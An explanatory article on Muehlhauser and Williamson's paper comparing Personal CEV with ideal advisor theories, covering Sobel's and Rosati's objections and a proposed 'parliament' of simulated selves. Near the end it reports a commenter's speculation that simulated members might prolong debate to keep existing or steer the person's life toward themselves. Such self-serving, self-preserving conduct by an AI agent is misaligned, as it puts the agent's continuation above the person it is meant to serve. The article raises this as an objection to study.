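# "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV": Muehlhauser and Williamson on extrapolating one person's values

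## The paper's question: what a better-informed you would want

"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" is a short paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson about how to work out what is good for a particular person, when people are often mistaken about what they want. Some moral philosophers hold ideal advisor theories, which say that a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Other philosophers have raised serious objections to ideal advisor theories, and Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether those objections also count against Yudkowsky's proposal.

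The paper began in December 2012 as a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, where Muehlhauser credited Williamson under the username crazy88. On 24 May 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, added a "cleaned-up version" to its research page and named both authors in the announcement, *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013). Muehlhauser was running MIRI at the time, and two months later he signed a fundraising letter as its executive director, *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013). MIRI lists the piece as a working paper in its catalogue of publications.

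Muehlhauser and Williamson describe their post as "not a particularly ambitious" one, meant mostly to place CEV "in the context of mainstream moral philosophy". Muehlhauser had a stake in the comparison because *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2013), which he wrote with Louie Helm, argues that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommends "ideal preference theories of value" as a promising basis for a machine's ethics. If philosophers had already found fatal faults in such theories, anyone hoping to build on them would need to know.

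### From desire to advice

Ideal advisor theories concern non-moral good, which is what makes a person's life go well for that person, apart from what is morally right. The simplest view, that whatever a person desires is good for them, fails when the person is misinformed. Someone might want to drink from a glass because they think it holds water when it holds bleach, and drinking it would be very bad for them.

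An obvious repair is to count only what the person would desire if fully informed. This handles the bleach case, since nobody who knew about the bleach would want to drink it unless they wished to be poisoned. But it fails in a more ordinary case. A person who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times. Their fully informed self already knows the times, so has no desire to look them up. If the good is what the informed self desires, then looking up the times does the actual person no good, even though they may miss the film if they don't.

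It was a mistake to ask what the informed self wants for itself, because the informed self and the actual self are in different situations and need different things. So several philosophers asked instead what the informed self would want the actual self to do. The informed self would tell the filmgoer to check the times and the thirsty person to leave the glass alone.

A full-information account is any theory on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. An ideal advisor theory is the kind of full-information account that the film example calls for. On such a theory, a person's good is what their ideal self would want their actual self to want or pursue. The philosopher Connie Rosati gave these theories their name in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) phrased the question a person asks on this view: "What would my fully informed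 self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?"

Muehlhauser and Williamson quote four earlier versions of the idea, which differ in what they require of the better-informed person. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. This requires little more than foresight. In 1971 John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life. For him, a person's good is the plan they would settle on after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including "what it would be like to carry out these plans". This requires more than it may seem to, because a person can know many facts about a life without knowing what it is like to live it.

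In his 1982 account of rational wants, John Harsanyi added conditions on how the person thinks. The person must always reason with the greatest possible care and be "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice", so someone who knows everything but is panicking does not qualify. Peter Railton's 1986 version introduced the advisor. For Railton, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in thinking or in fitting means to ends.

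Only Railton's wording clearly avoids the problem in the film example. Sidgwick and Harsanyi, as quoted, both ask what the informed person would desire, and the informed person does not desire to look up session times. Rawls is harder to place, since a plan for an actual life could presumably include looking them up. Muehlhauser and Williamson still put all four under Rosati's label. This does little harm, because most of the problems they go on to discuss come from trying to make someone fully informed, which all four accounts require. None of the four is an ideal observer theory, the view Roderick Firth set out in 1952. That view explains moral judgements by the reactions of an impartial and fully informed onlooker rather than by the advice of a better-informed version of oneself.

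### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky came to the idea as a designer who wanted to know what to make a powerful AI do. In the main example in Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts.

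Knowledge is only one of the things Yudkowsky would change. He defines the CEV of humankind, "in poetic terms", by a string of conditions, and explains each with a small case:

- "Knew more" covers Fred and the diamond.
- "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who after another week's thought would see and prefer a much simpler way. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to include thinking better as well as faster.
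- "Were more the people we wished we were" is for conflicts within a person. Fred decides to murder Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In truth Fred hates Steve, and Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
- "Had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating each person as if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell. People change by dealing with one another, and the extrapolation has to include that.

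Each such change takes the imagined person further from the real one. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. He also tracks "spread", which is unpredictability in what the person would come to want, and "muddle", which is self-contradiction. All three should make the AI more cautious, and more so about acting than about refraining. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky does not think this is a good reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, though it probably is one to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

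A long comment under the LessWrong post, evidently by Yudkowsky, explains more clearly how a machine would do this. Telling a programmer that a chess program should make good moves doesn't help them write it. They need a definition of winning that a computer can check. The program can then search ahead through possible positions, and even if perfect play would take far too much computing power, the programmer has something definite to approximate. CEV is an attempt to define benefiting people in a similarly concrete way. The AI first watches a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. An accurate model will predict that the person drinks the bleach. The AI then separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. This time the model predicts that the person will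 ask for water. Yudkowsky does not suggest that the separation would be easy, since an accurate model of how a human decides would be very messy.

The approach is indirect because designers may be wrong about what is good. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website Yudkowsky contributed to, gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence. They would have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and everyone after them would have had to live with the result. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, recommends building a system that discovers what goals we would want it to have on reflection, rather than programming in a particular moral theory. Yudkowsky calls CEV the "initial dynamic", meaning the procedure an AI starts with. Tarleton explains that it would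 extrapolate our volition once and could output an ordinary set of goals for a superintelligent machine, so CEV need not govern the world permanently.

According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV is much too complicated a goal for a first advanced AI, which should carry out some limited task instead. CEV might then be a goal that everyone on a project could accept for their second advanced AI.

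### One person and all of humanity

Yudkowsky's definition is about humankind. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish Global CEV, the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole, from Personal CEV, the extrapolated volition of one individual. Fred and the boxes is a case of Personal CEV. Global CEV also needs a way to get from billions of individuals to a course of action. Yudkowsky looks for strong agreement between people's extrapolated volitions rather than a simple majority vote, and he allows for how strongly and how clearly each person wants something. A firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent.

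In a note, Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish two ways of describing a better-informed self. An idealized agent is a version of a person defined by ideal traits, such as complete logical knowledge and infinite speed of thought, however it came to have them. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after specified changes or experiences. It does not have to be ideal in any respect, but there must be a route to it from the actual person. CEV and some ideal advisor theories rely on extrapolation. The paper's main text uses "ideal" loosely for both.

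Another of Yudkowsky's cases illustrates why the route matters. This time Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question for his volition is what the code of a safe AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, in which he would learn new skills and face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. If his education went differently, he would probably write a different AI, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognize the people he might turn into. Different routes lead to many possible Freds, who may disagree, and this is easy to miss when "the" fully informed Fred is described only by a list of ideal traits.

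### The argument from Personal to Global CEV

The reason for bringing the philosophers in at all is an argument that can be set out in four lines:

1. To work out Global CEV, it may be necessary to work out Personal CEV, at least in part.
2. Personal CEV resembles ideal advisor theories.
3. Ideal advisor theories have well-known difficulties.
4. So those difficulties may make it impossible to determine Global CEV.

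Muehlhauser and Williamson hedge both their opening premise and their conclusion with "might" or "may", and the hedges are needed. Yudkowsky's text supports the claim that Global CEV depends on Personal CEV, since he defines coherence as agreement between many individual volitions. But he also wants people extrapolated together, including their influence on one another, so the AI would not extrapolate each person separately and then combine the results.

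That picture does fit a variant of CEV that Tarleton suggested, which Muehlhauser and Williamson cite as a clear example of the dependence. In Tarleton's scheme, the AI first extrapolates each individual's preferences by correcting their factual errors and letting them reflect. Once that is finished, the extrapolated people negotiate a combined utility function, a single scoring of outcomes, for the superintelligence to follow. The negotiation needs these extrapolated people, so the scheme depends on someone being able to say what it is to extrapolate one person correctly.

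For other versions, a lot depends on how much of each person's volition the AI needs to know. Arbital contrasts being turned into paperclips, a stock example of what an AI with a pointless goal might do to people, with choosing pizza toppings. Nearly everyone, however extrapolated, would object to being turned into paperclips, but they would still disagree about the toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. If Global CEV requires only this, it could work despite a lot of uncertainty about which life would be best for Fred. If a method of extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, Arbital's advice is to suspect the method.

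Personal CEV closely resembles ideal advisor theories. Railton's conditions of fuller information and better reasoning correspond to knowing more and thinking faster, and his phrase about what a person would want himself to want is similar to Yudkowsky's point that we may want things we do not want to want. The cheesecake case also has the advisor's structure, since the preferences of far-off selves bear on what present people should do. The large difference, which Muehlhauser and Williamson rely on later, is that the philosophers were defining a person's good, while Personal CEV is a way of finding it out.

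Muehlhauser and Williamson take four objections to ideal advisor theories from a 1994 article by the philosopher David Sobel and apply each in turn to Personal CEV. They add that some objections to these theories may affect Global CEV directly, even if a particular approach to Personal CEV avoids them, but they leave that possibility outside the scope of the paper.

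## The case against a fully informed advisor: Sobel and Rosati

Rawls wanted the person choosing a plan of life to know what it would be like to carry it out. David Sobel's objections start from the difficulty of knowing this about every life a person could lead. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he concluded that the full-information approach is "unworkable". A review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews ranks this as the most serious objection in thirty years to subjectivism, the family of views that a person's good depends on their own desires. Sobel is not hostile to subjectivism, since he reprinted the article in a book that defends it.

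### Living every possible life

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, uses a choice between two films to show how much a fully informed advisor would need. The chooser needs information about both films, the ability to understand it, and knowledge of how each film would affect them, which Shemmer thinks they could get only by watching both. An advisor comparing lives would apparently have to have lived them.

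Sobel claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger 2024) quotes his description of "revelatory experiences", in which people who already know the facts vividly discover that they had been "dead to the import" of them. He also claims that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another in an unbiased way. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls his example of all the first kisses a person might have. An advisor who had been through several could not experience the next one the way somebody who had never kissed anyone would.

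This defeats the obvious procedure, the serial model, in which the advisor lives the possible lives one after another while remembering the earlier ones. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of a person whose possible lives all include the year 1963. In many of those lives they hear that John F. Kennedy has been assassinated, but the news would have its real effect on the advisor only the first time.

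So Sobel turns to the amnesia model. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, then does the same with the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to a dream that seems real while it lasts. On waking, the dreamer remembers it along with earlier dreams and can tell it apart from waking life. Sobel aims two of his four objections at this model alone. The other two would remain even if someone found a better way to inform the advisor.

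### Judging a life without living it

Some philosophers reject the premise that an advisor has to take up the viewpoint of a life in order to assess it. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 doctoral thesis that knowing certain things are true of a life can be enough, because knowing what something is like is different from evaluating it. He is right about the difference, since a person can know exactly what night shifts are like and still have to decide how much they matter. But that decision may depend on knowing what they are like, which is all Sobel needs. Someone who has only read about night shifts may give them too little weight.

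The philosopher L. A. Paul made a similar claim about ordinary decisions in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, and Villiger counts Sobel and Rosati among her forerunners. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. On Paul's account, a rational chooser gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Part of the value of being a parent lies in what it is like. Paul thinks the chooser has to imagine this to value it, and cannot imagine it without having had that kind of experience, so the calculation fails at its first step. Parenthood may also change what the person prefers, so they have to decide whether to choose by their old preferences or their new ones.

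Paul's argument supports Sobel less directly than it may seem to. She is writing about people who must choose before having an experience, whereas the advisor has unlimited information. She also insists that people imagine an outcome partly because she wants their choice to be authentic, but an advisor only has to get the answer right. Villiger explains that, for Paul, even a person who miraculously knew how good parenthood would be for them would not choose authentically unless they had imagined it.

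Critics have also questioned how often imagination fails. Some argue that people can roughly imagine parenthood from similar experiences or from what parents tell them. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. An ideal advisor would presumably do much better than the people in those studies. But the critics accept that imagination may fail completely in a few cases, such as seeing red for the first time or becoming a vampire. Sobel claims only that *some* lives have to be experienced, so these exceptions are enough for his argument, though they may not include many lives that people could actually lead. Paul gives stronger support to Sobel's other claim, that living one life can spoil the advisor's judgement of another. If living a life changes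 a person's preferences, the advisor will come out of each life wanting different things.

### Too many voices

Sobel's first objection, in Muehlhauser and Williamson's numbering, is that each person has too many possible advisors, because a person's evaluative perspective (the concerns and sensibilities from which they judge a life) changes over time. Campbell illustrates this with Susan, who is now fifty. A fully informed Susan of fifty might give different advice from a fully informed Susan of twenty or five, and it is unclear whose advice determines her good.

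Muehlhauser and Williamson consider three solutions and find problems with all of them. One is to choose a single perspective and ignore the rest, but any choice seems arbitrary. Choosing the end of Susan's life, because she will have learned the most by then, only increases the number of advisors. As Campbell points out, she may have many years left, and they could go in a huge number of ways, each ending with a different elderly Susan.

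We could also combine the advice, but that requires a way of weighing one advisor's preferences against another's. Suppose the Susan of twenty gives a life of travel 9 points and a settled life 3, while the Susan of fifty gives travel 40 and the settled life 50. If we add their scores, the settled life wins by 53 to 49. But the older Susan may just be using bigger numbers. If we divide hers by ten, travel wins by 13 to 8. We can't tell from their preferences which scale is right. Economists and philosophers have long had this difficulty in comparing the well-being of different people, and Muehlhauser and Williamson note that it arises here within one person.

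The advisors also seem unlikely to all agree, though it would help if they did, and anyone who believes they would has to argue for it. The philosopher David Velleman had already given a reason for doubt in 1988. Nobody can know everything, so making a person fully informed would mean changing their psychology a great deal, and there may be many ways to do that. Even one person at a single moment could then have several fully informed versions who want different things.

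Campbell does argue for agreement, by changing the advisor's task. His advisor experiences the possible lives with amnesia and compares them in pairs, reliving them as often as necessary. The advisor says only which life felt better on the whole, or "roughly equal" when it is too close to tell. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one for each tie. Suppose the advisor cannot separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X felt better than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, which ranks them despite the ties. Campbell expects the ranking to be accurate without being perfectly precise. He also expects all advisors to produce much the same ranking, because how good a life felt is a fact about the life and does not depend on who is looking back at it.

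Campbell gets agreement by asking an easier question than the one ideal advisor theories are meant to answer. He measures how good a life is from the inside, which he treats as only a restricted form of well-being. He allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that their advisor would probably not want it for them. A woman's life ranks no lower because of her husband's affair with her sister, as long as she never finds out and stays happy. Campbell also concedes that if there is no fact about how satisfying a life is, the problem of too many voices returns, and he knows of no adequate solution.

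A defender of the theories could instead accept the disagreement and say that neither life is better for Susan when her advisors differ. This is plausible if they differ only over close cases, but if they differ over most of the major choices in her life, such a theory implies very little about what is good for her.

### Memory and madness

Sobel's second objection concerns the moment when the advisor's memories return. All of those lives now shape the advisor's evaluative perspective, which may be very different from the one they had during any single life. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain that suddenly remembering a life from this new perspective may be quite unlike having lived it. Amnesia lets the advisor experience each first kiss as new, but they compare the kisses only afterwards, when each is one memory among thousands.

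Campbell gives his advisor an idealized memory, which preserves how each moment felt at the time, whatever the person later thought of it. If the advisor remembers a barely satisfying life as unsatisfying, the memory is wrong, and the advisor can relive the life to correct it. This works well for judging how a life felt but less well for judging what it was worth, because a perfect memory of having cared about something does not make a person care about it now.

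Don Loeb, who also criticized full-information accounts in 1995, worried that going through the lives over and over would leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that with amnesia every repetition is like the first. Sobel's third objection is that the amnesia process might drive the advisor insane, making them unfit to advise anyone.

Ideal advisor theories already stipulate that the advisor is rational and well-informed, but Muehlhauser and Williamson explain why also stipulating sanity might not work. The advisor has to be enough like Susan for their wishes to have some bearing on her good. Perhaps anyone that much like her would go mad, in which case she has no suitable advisor.

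Shemmer describes a less extreme gap between a person and their informed self. An uneducated labourer's informed self has studied mathematics and enjoyed proving difficult theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer. Railton's version avoids this by asking the informed self for advice, but it still needs an advisor who is sane and similar enough to the person to give it. Sobel's worry about madness is the most speculative of his four objections, since nobody knows how a human mind would cope with a process that no human has been through.

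### Better off dead

The fourth objection is that the advisor may think the actual person would be better off dead. The advisor has known a far better existence than any real human life, so it may find a real one too limited to be worth having. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to how we might see our own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. Such a life might still be worth living, but someone who remembered life before the accident could find this hard to see.

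Sobel objects to the reasoning that might lead an advisor to recommend death, not to the recommendation itself, since death may sometimes be the best thing for a person. The advisor might judge a life by how far it falls short of the advisor's own, when the question is how good it is for the person living it.

Shemmer shows that these theories cannot easily fix this by requiring the advisor to be benevolent. Being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their well-being, which is what the theories are meant to explain, so the explanation would be circular. Without the requirement, an advisor's wishes may have nothing to do with the person's good. In Shemmer's example, an advisor who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self may only have a perverse desire to see that self suffer. Benevolence would not solve Sobel's problem anyway, because his advisor may sincerely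 want the best for the person and be wrong about what that is.

### Rosati: an advisor you may not care about

The forum text of the MIRI paper uses Rosati's name for these theories but examines only Sobel's objections. Her article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, came out in January 1995, six months after Sobel's, and raises two other objections.

Rosati argues that what is good for you must connect with something you care about, and that a fully informed advisor may not care about the same things as you. Norlin recounts Rosati's example of a person who freely points out their friends' faults and failures. To understand how uncomfortable this makes the friends, the advisor has to empathize with them. The actual person may lack that empathy, and so may be unmoved by what the advisor wants. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate, who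 has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

The objection assumes a form of motivational internalism. On this view, learning that you would want something under ideal conditions should have some "pull for you" (Rosati's phrase, quoted by Shemmer), even if the thing itself doesn't appeal to you. Rosati argues that it may have none, because the person can reply that the advisor is "not really her".

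Rosati is not sure how much this proves. She allows that people could accept the authority of an informed self who addressed the concerns that made them want a better-informed view. But she also worries that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that it might give them repugnant traits. Shemmer describes a related case that does not depend on internalism. The advisor goes through a religious conversion that the evidence allows but does not require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable for that person, even if they knew what their advisor wanted.

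Norlin leaves open whether real people would care about their advisor's wishes, because that is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on what counts as caring about something. Rosati argues that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motivations. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by counting ideals among a person's motivations. Yudkowsky's Fred hates Steve but hopes one day to be free of hatred, and this ideal gives him a reason to listen to a less hateful version of himself. A blunt friend with no wish to be kinder has no such reason, so the reply works only for people whose ideals already support the advice.

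### Rosati: an advisor with no character

Rosati's other objection is that the idea of a fully informed advisor may be incoherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one does not change your tastes. Norlin contrasts this with her example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, which involves choosing whether to develop or suppress certain sensibilities. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that they would have no independent personality from which to prefer either.

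Shemmer thinks Sobel and Rosati raise the same basic objection. To compare the lives, the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. Shemmer thinks this objection succeeds against Railton's account as it stands. Norlin is less convinced, arguing that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

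Campbell admits that nobody could at the same time fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same time either, and we still compare them. He also considers an advisor who is obtuse between lives and so cannot appreciate other people's viewpoints when comparing the lives. He expects that living so many lives would make the advisor less obtuse.

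The ice cream reply is a good answer to the demand that the advisor appreciate everything at once. But it leaves open what the advisor would prefer after appreciating each life in turn, and Rosati doubts that the advisor would still be someone who could have a preference. Campbell can avoid this problem because his advisor only reports which life felt better. He grants that the demand for a point of view applies more naturally to Railton's account, where the advisor's reactions determine what is valuable. So his reply defends his own ranking better than it defends ideal advisor theories.

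### Settling for less information

A theorist could drop the requirement of full information but keep the rest of the theory. Norlin compares views of this kind to the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. On these views, something is good for a person if it would look good to them when they are well informed and meet certain other conditions, though they need not know everything. Norlin suggests requiring the person to know all they are capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information.

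Mark Murphy suggested in 1999 that a more modest requirement might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. It would certainly help with some of them. If the advisor need not know what every life is like, the theory doesn't need the amnesia model, and Sobel's objections about memory and madness no longer apply. The advisor would also have less experience of perfection to make an ordinary life look bad by comparison. But the problem of too many voices would remain, because Susan's concerns change between the ages of twenty and fifty however much she knows.

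The theorist would also have to say how much information is enough. Loeb warned that if we count only the science of a person's own time, their good depends too much on when they happened to live. By that standard, smoking would have been bad for smokers only once research had shown that cigarettes cause lung cancer, even though the disease was already killing them.

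## Two answers: a parliament of selves, and a model of present values

Murphy would ask the advisor to know less, whereas Muehlhauser and Williamson use many advisors, none of whom has to know everything. An AI would simulate several versions of a person, starting from various times in their life and following different paths of development. It would then put some of them in a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade votes. Susan's parliament might include a self who left home at twenty to travel, one who stayed and married, and one who changed careers at fifty. Their joint decision would be the AI's estimate of what is good for her.

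Muehlhauser and Williamson claim that this parliamentary model avoids at least three of Sobel's four objections. In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky sketched a different design in which nobody has to live the lives being compared, even in simulation.

### A parliament for moral theories

The idea comes from *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post in which Bostrom (2009) addressed a different problem, how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. Suppose an action raises total happiness by 5 units but lowers average happiness by 2. If total happiness matters on one theory and average happiness on another, it is unclear how to weigh the 5 against the 2, even if you know how probable you find each theory.

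Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, imagined a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. If you give 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism, you would live mostly for yourself but might donate some of your income to reducing risks to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on everything they care less about in exchange.

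Under ordinary majority rule, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. So Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This makes even a small minority worth bargaining with. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Bostrom called the whole model "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was under-determined.

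Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, added some detail and recommended the same voting rule. They also found serious weaknesses. With three equal groups of delegates, option A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each by two to one. Making decisions one at a time can also produce a series of choices that every delegate likes less than some other series. A single vote on a whole life would avoid this, but no human could work out the result. This difficulty matters less for CEV, which already assumes a very powerful AI.

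Newberry and Ord also point out that political theorists don't agree on the best parliament to copy. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the parliamentary approach is so underspecified that its behaviour is largely indeterminate, and instead develops a version based on bargaining theory.

### Votes, trades and strength of preference

Bostrom and Ord's model loses something when it is applied to selves, which they were not writing about. For example, suppose three selves vote by majority on two changes to a person's life, P and Q. Each self scores the changes on its own scale, and a positive score means it wants the change.

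| | Change P | Change Q | Result if both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Second self | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Third self | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If they all vote for what they want, both changes fail two to one. But the first self would happily accept Q to get P, and the second would accept P to get Q. If these two trade votes, both changes pass.

To make the trade, the first self only has to compare their own 5 with their own 1. Nobody needs to know whether one self's units are the same size as another's, and Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage of their parliament too. But we need a common scale to tell whether the trade was good for the person. If all the units are the same size, the total is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. If the third self's units are five times as large, the total is 4 + 4 − 10 = −2, although the vote is the same.

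If two more selves with the third self's preferences join the parliament, both changes fail by three votes to two, even if the first two selves trade votes. Bostrom's imaginary lottery would not help, because the first two have nothing to offer the other three. The result therefore depends on which selves the AI includes in the parliament.

Bostrom's parliament gives each moral theory delegates in proportion to its probability, so splitting utilitarianism into ten varieties does not change their combined share. Susan's possible selves have no such fixed share, so three versions of her who differ only in which town they moved to could count as three members or as one. The AI could give each path seats according to how likely Susan is to follow it, but then an excellent life that she is unlikely to find for herself would get almost no votes. Muehlhauser and Williamson say that selecting the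 members may need care, but they do not propose a rule.

An experiment suggests how much this choice could matter. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 about a decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked to AI-generated versions of themselves, thirty years older, who had supposedly lived with one of the choices. People who met only one future self tended to move towards that self's choice. Those who met both moved in both directions, and adding a third self with a new option made people more likely to choose it. The avatars were language models with no special knowledge of how the lives would go, and they did not vote. The study is evidence about persuasion, but a parliament whose members bargain would presumably be open to persuasion too.

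### Adding up the selves instead

If the AI could put the selves' preferences on a common scale, it could add them up without a vote. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) recommends taking a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value each outcome. His example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will value the police job at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same.

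Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest. The police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so the police job wins if α is less than 5/7. With equal weights it wins 6.5 to 5, but if her present self gets a weight of 0.8, it loses 4.4 to 5. Pettigrew's method therefore has its own version of the seating problem, and the second half of his book is about how to set the weights.

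The scores also need a common scale, as the advice of the younger and older Susan did. Pettigrew considers scoring each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. But then someone who imagined worse and worse tortures would raise the score of everything better, including eating a lemon ice cream, without enjoying the ice cream more.

His own solution relies on a person's ability to compare differences. Aneri might judge that her liking for some outcome has grown by as much as the gap between two outcomes she used to compare. Two such judgements are enough to fix the scale, but they require a later self who remembers the earlier one's values. Two Susans whose lives diverged at twenty don't remember each other's later lives, but each could compare herself with Susan at twenty. That might link their scales, though only if both remember her accurately.

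An AI can also set the weights without anyone deciding on them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that represents its user by a running average of the values the user has held so far. In Pettigrew's terms, the assistant gives future selves no weight. In the model, its influence also pulls users back towards their older values, which can leave them with values that no longer suit their circumstances.

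One commenter asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within a person when nobody thinks an ordinary parliament settles how to compare the well-being of different people. People accept votes they lose partly because voting is a fair way for different people to share power. Susan's possible selves are all supposed to advise on one life, so fairness between them matters only if it leads to better advice. Trading votes is especially odd, because it could lead a self who has learned that P is bad for Susan to support P in return for a favour.

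Other recent projects use AI to simulate negotiation or debate between different people or moral outlooks, rather than between one person's possible selves. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) has a language model work out what the people affected by a decision would agree to, and *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) assembles panels of AI characters with different ethical views to debate medical dilemmas. These systems show that a language model can be told to run such a process, but not how to choose a person's possible selves or make them accurate.

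### How many objections does the parliament avoid?

The parliament addresses the objection about too many voices by combining them, but it replaces the arbitrary choice of whose advice to follow with a choice of which selves to include. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew what their own parliaments had decided. This is plausible, but it is a modest standard that talking to two or three of the members might also meet.

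The objections about memory and madness apply to the amnesia model, in which one advisor experiences every life but may then be unable to judge them properly. In the parliament, no member has to recover the memories of thousands of lives, so both objections fail as Sobel stated them. But his reasons for introducing amnesia remain. If some lives can be judged only by living them, no member can compare all the lives, because each knows only their own from the inside and the others by description. Muehlhauser and Williamson also accept that members may misjudge how valuable parts of their own lives are.

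Muehlhauser and Williamson worry that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing the parliament's members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". This is easier to deal with than Sobel's version of the problem, because the AI only needs to find some sane members who are enough like the person.

Muehlhauser and Williamson do not claim to have answered the fourth objection, that an advisor may think the actual person better off dead. The parliament might reduce this danger, since a member who has lived one fairly ordinary life has less perfection to compare it with. But CEV also calls for members who know more and think faster than any real person. If that makes all of them look down on ordinary lives, voting won't correct the bias.

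Rosati's doubt that a fully informed advisor could have a character of their own is less of a problem here. One member can live a life of sympathetic attention to others and another a life of obtuseness, so no member has to appreciate both. Her worry that people may not care what their advisor wants is harder to answer. Susan might care about the wishes of a self much like her, but the parliament could reach a compromise that none of its members would have chosen for her, and she may wonder why it should matter to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related objection that combining a person's preferences at different times ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

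### Members with interests of their own

The members might not try to help the actual person. A commenter under Muehlhauser and Williamson's post suggested that they might keep debating for as long as possible, because they exist only while the parliament sits. Each might argue for whatever life would make the person most like that member. Or they might decide that the person is somebody else and make that person's life as amusing as possible. Bostrom's parliament avoids this problem because its delegates exist only to represent their theories and, unlike simulated people, have no concerns of their own.

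The simulated selves might also matter morally. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that the simulations would probably have to be reasonably accurate, and that we could then have responsibilities to the selves we create. More accurate simulations should give more reliable advice, but they are also more likely to be able to suffer. Some of their lives would presumably be miserable. If the AI simulated a hundred selves for each of eight billion people, it would create 800 billion of them and have to decide what to do with them after the vote.

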